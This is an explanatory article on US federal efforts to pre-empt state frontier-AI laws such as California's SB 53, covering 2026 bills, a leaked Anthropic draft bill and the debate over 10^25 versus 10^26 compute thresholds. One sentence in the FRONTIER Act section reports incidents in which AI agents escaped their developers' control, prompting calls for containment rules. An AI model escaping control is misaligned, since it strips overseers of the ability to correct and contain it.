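Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that the White House supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, arguing against 50 different sets of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without new legislation. His December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and prepared restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would pre-empt existing and future state AI laws.

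An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force. The task force could argue that California is in practice regulating the whole country, because developers release the same model everywhere. That argument has been harder to make since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. A free speech challenge looks more promising, because forcing developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk resembles the forced opinion that a federal appeals court objected to in 2024.

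OpenAI proposed a cooperative approach it called "reverse federalism". Under this proposal, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it, Congress would write the recent laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then pre-empt the states. If Congress copied the state laws' definitions as well as their duties, the 10^26 figure would return to federal law.

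Several federal proposals followed in 2026. Those from June to October would have pre-empted state laws on frontier AI, while the later ones would leave stronger state laws in place:

| Date | Proposal | Effect on laws such as SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| June | Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Pre-empts state laws on AI development for three years |
| July | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Pre-empts state laws on frontier AI |
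| October | Anthropic's leaked draft | Pre-empts them, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| November | FRONTIER Act, revised | Sets a federal minimum |
| December | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) and MONITOR Act | Leave stronger state laws in place |

The June draft came from Representative Obernolte, who had questioned Secretary Raimondo about the BIS survey two years earlier. Its requirements applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The article also quoted Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, calling pre-emption a "non-starter". Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explained that states could still have regulated how companies deploy AI. But SB 53 largely concerns how companies develop and test models, so it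 would have lost much of its effect for three years.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Pressure for a stronger law grew over the summer after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add containment rules (Kelley (2026)). That month, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders, asking Congress to set a strong minimum and let states go beyond it (ARI (2026)).

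In November, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported that Trahan had rewritten her bill to set a federal minimum, in the same week that California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Two more bills followed in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. None of the three bills would pre-empt stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

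A federal minimum would let a state keep its 10^26 threshold even if Congress chose a different trigger. A company might then have to apply two tests to the same model, which would be inconvenient but not very difficult if it already knows its revenue and training compute.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has changed its mind about the right threshold more than once. Its July 2025 proposal for a transparency law used only company size, with suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending (PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*). Two months later it accepted SB 53's 10^26. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law for developers that meet two conditions:

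- they develop models that take more than 10^25 operations to train;
- they earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Chief executive Dario Amodei repeated both conditions in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month. Under the framework, a government agency would also review the criteria at least once a year. The framework says that developers may eventually need less compute to train dangerous models, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

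Anthropic turned these ideas into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order to block it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The draft would pre-empt state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Disclosure and incident reporting are the main duties in SB 53.

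David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the draft the next day in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei published a letter urging Congress to act. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported his argument that compliance costs would burden small developers more than large ones. The article put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

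The figure of 10^27 is plausible because the largest published estimate, about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, is for a model more than a year old. A start-up could afford a training run of 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost at about $7 million in 2024, and it would now be closer to $3.5 million if computing has kept getting cheaper at the rate they cite.

Sacks's conclusion about small firms does not follow if the draft keeps the framework's revenue or spending condition. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language, so it probably does, at least for the main duties. Consider two companies:

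| Company | Largest model | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered by the framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up | 4 × 10^25 operations | $40 million | $150 million | No |
| An established software company | 2 × 10^25 operations | $600 million | $300 million | Yes |

Neither company would be a frontier developer under SB 53. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore mainly affect large companies whose models are well behind the frontier. The strongest part of Sacks's argument is the word "eventually", because the framework adjusts its $500 million figure only for inflation, and more companies will earn that much from AI as it spreads through the economy. Even so, "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because a company would still have to train a large model to be covered.

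Amodei had answered the general charge in August, two months before the leak. He said that Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it favored exempted firms below a certain revenue, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

After the leak, Anthropic was mostly answering critics who thought the draft too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's reply. Cimino promised to rewrite the pre-emption section so that states kept an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He defended using a court to block models, but accepted that the burden of proof must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He also said it was probably time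 to reconsider the "risk thresholds", meaning the numbers of deaths and dollars, not the number of operations.

Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was too rigid, because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws pre-empted, only Congress could have made the rules stricter. The criticism is fair, and the rigidity is odd in a draft from Anthropic, whose own framework calls for yearly reviews and a role for agency rulemaking.

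There is a better case for 10^25 than Sacks allows. He measures the threshold against the largest models, and by that standard 10^26 is also out of date, at a tenth of the frontier. Anthropic says it based its figure on how much training a potentially dangerous model needs, which can fall while the frontier rises. About 32 months passed between the signing of the 2023 order and Anthropic's proposal. At the rate MIRI cited to BIS, one halving every eight months, the compute needed for a given level of performance would have halved four times:

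10^26 ÷ 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations.

On that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 operations in mid-2026 would be somewhat more capable than one trained with 10^26 in late 2023. Legislators who want to keep covering models as capable as those that concerned the Biden administration could therefore reasonably choose 10^25. To cover only the leading developers, they would choose something closer to 10^27. The 10^26 figure in state laws is now between the two and doesn't suit either aim particularly well.
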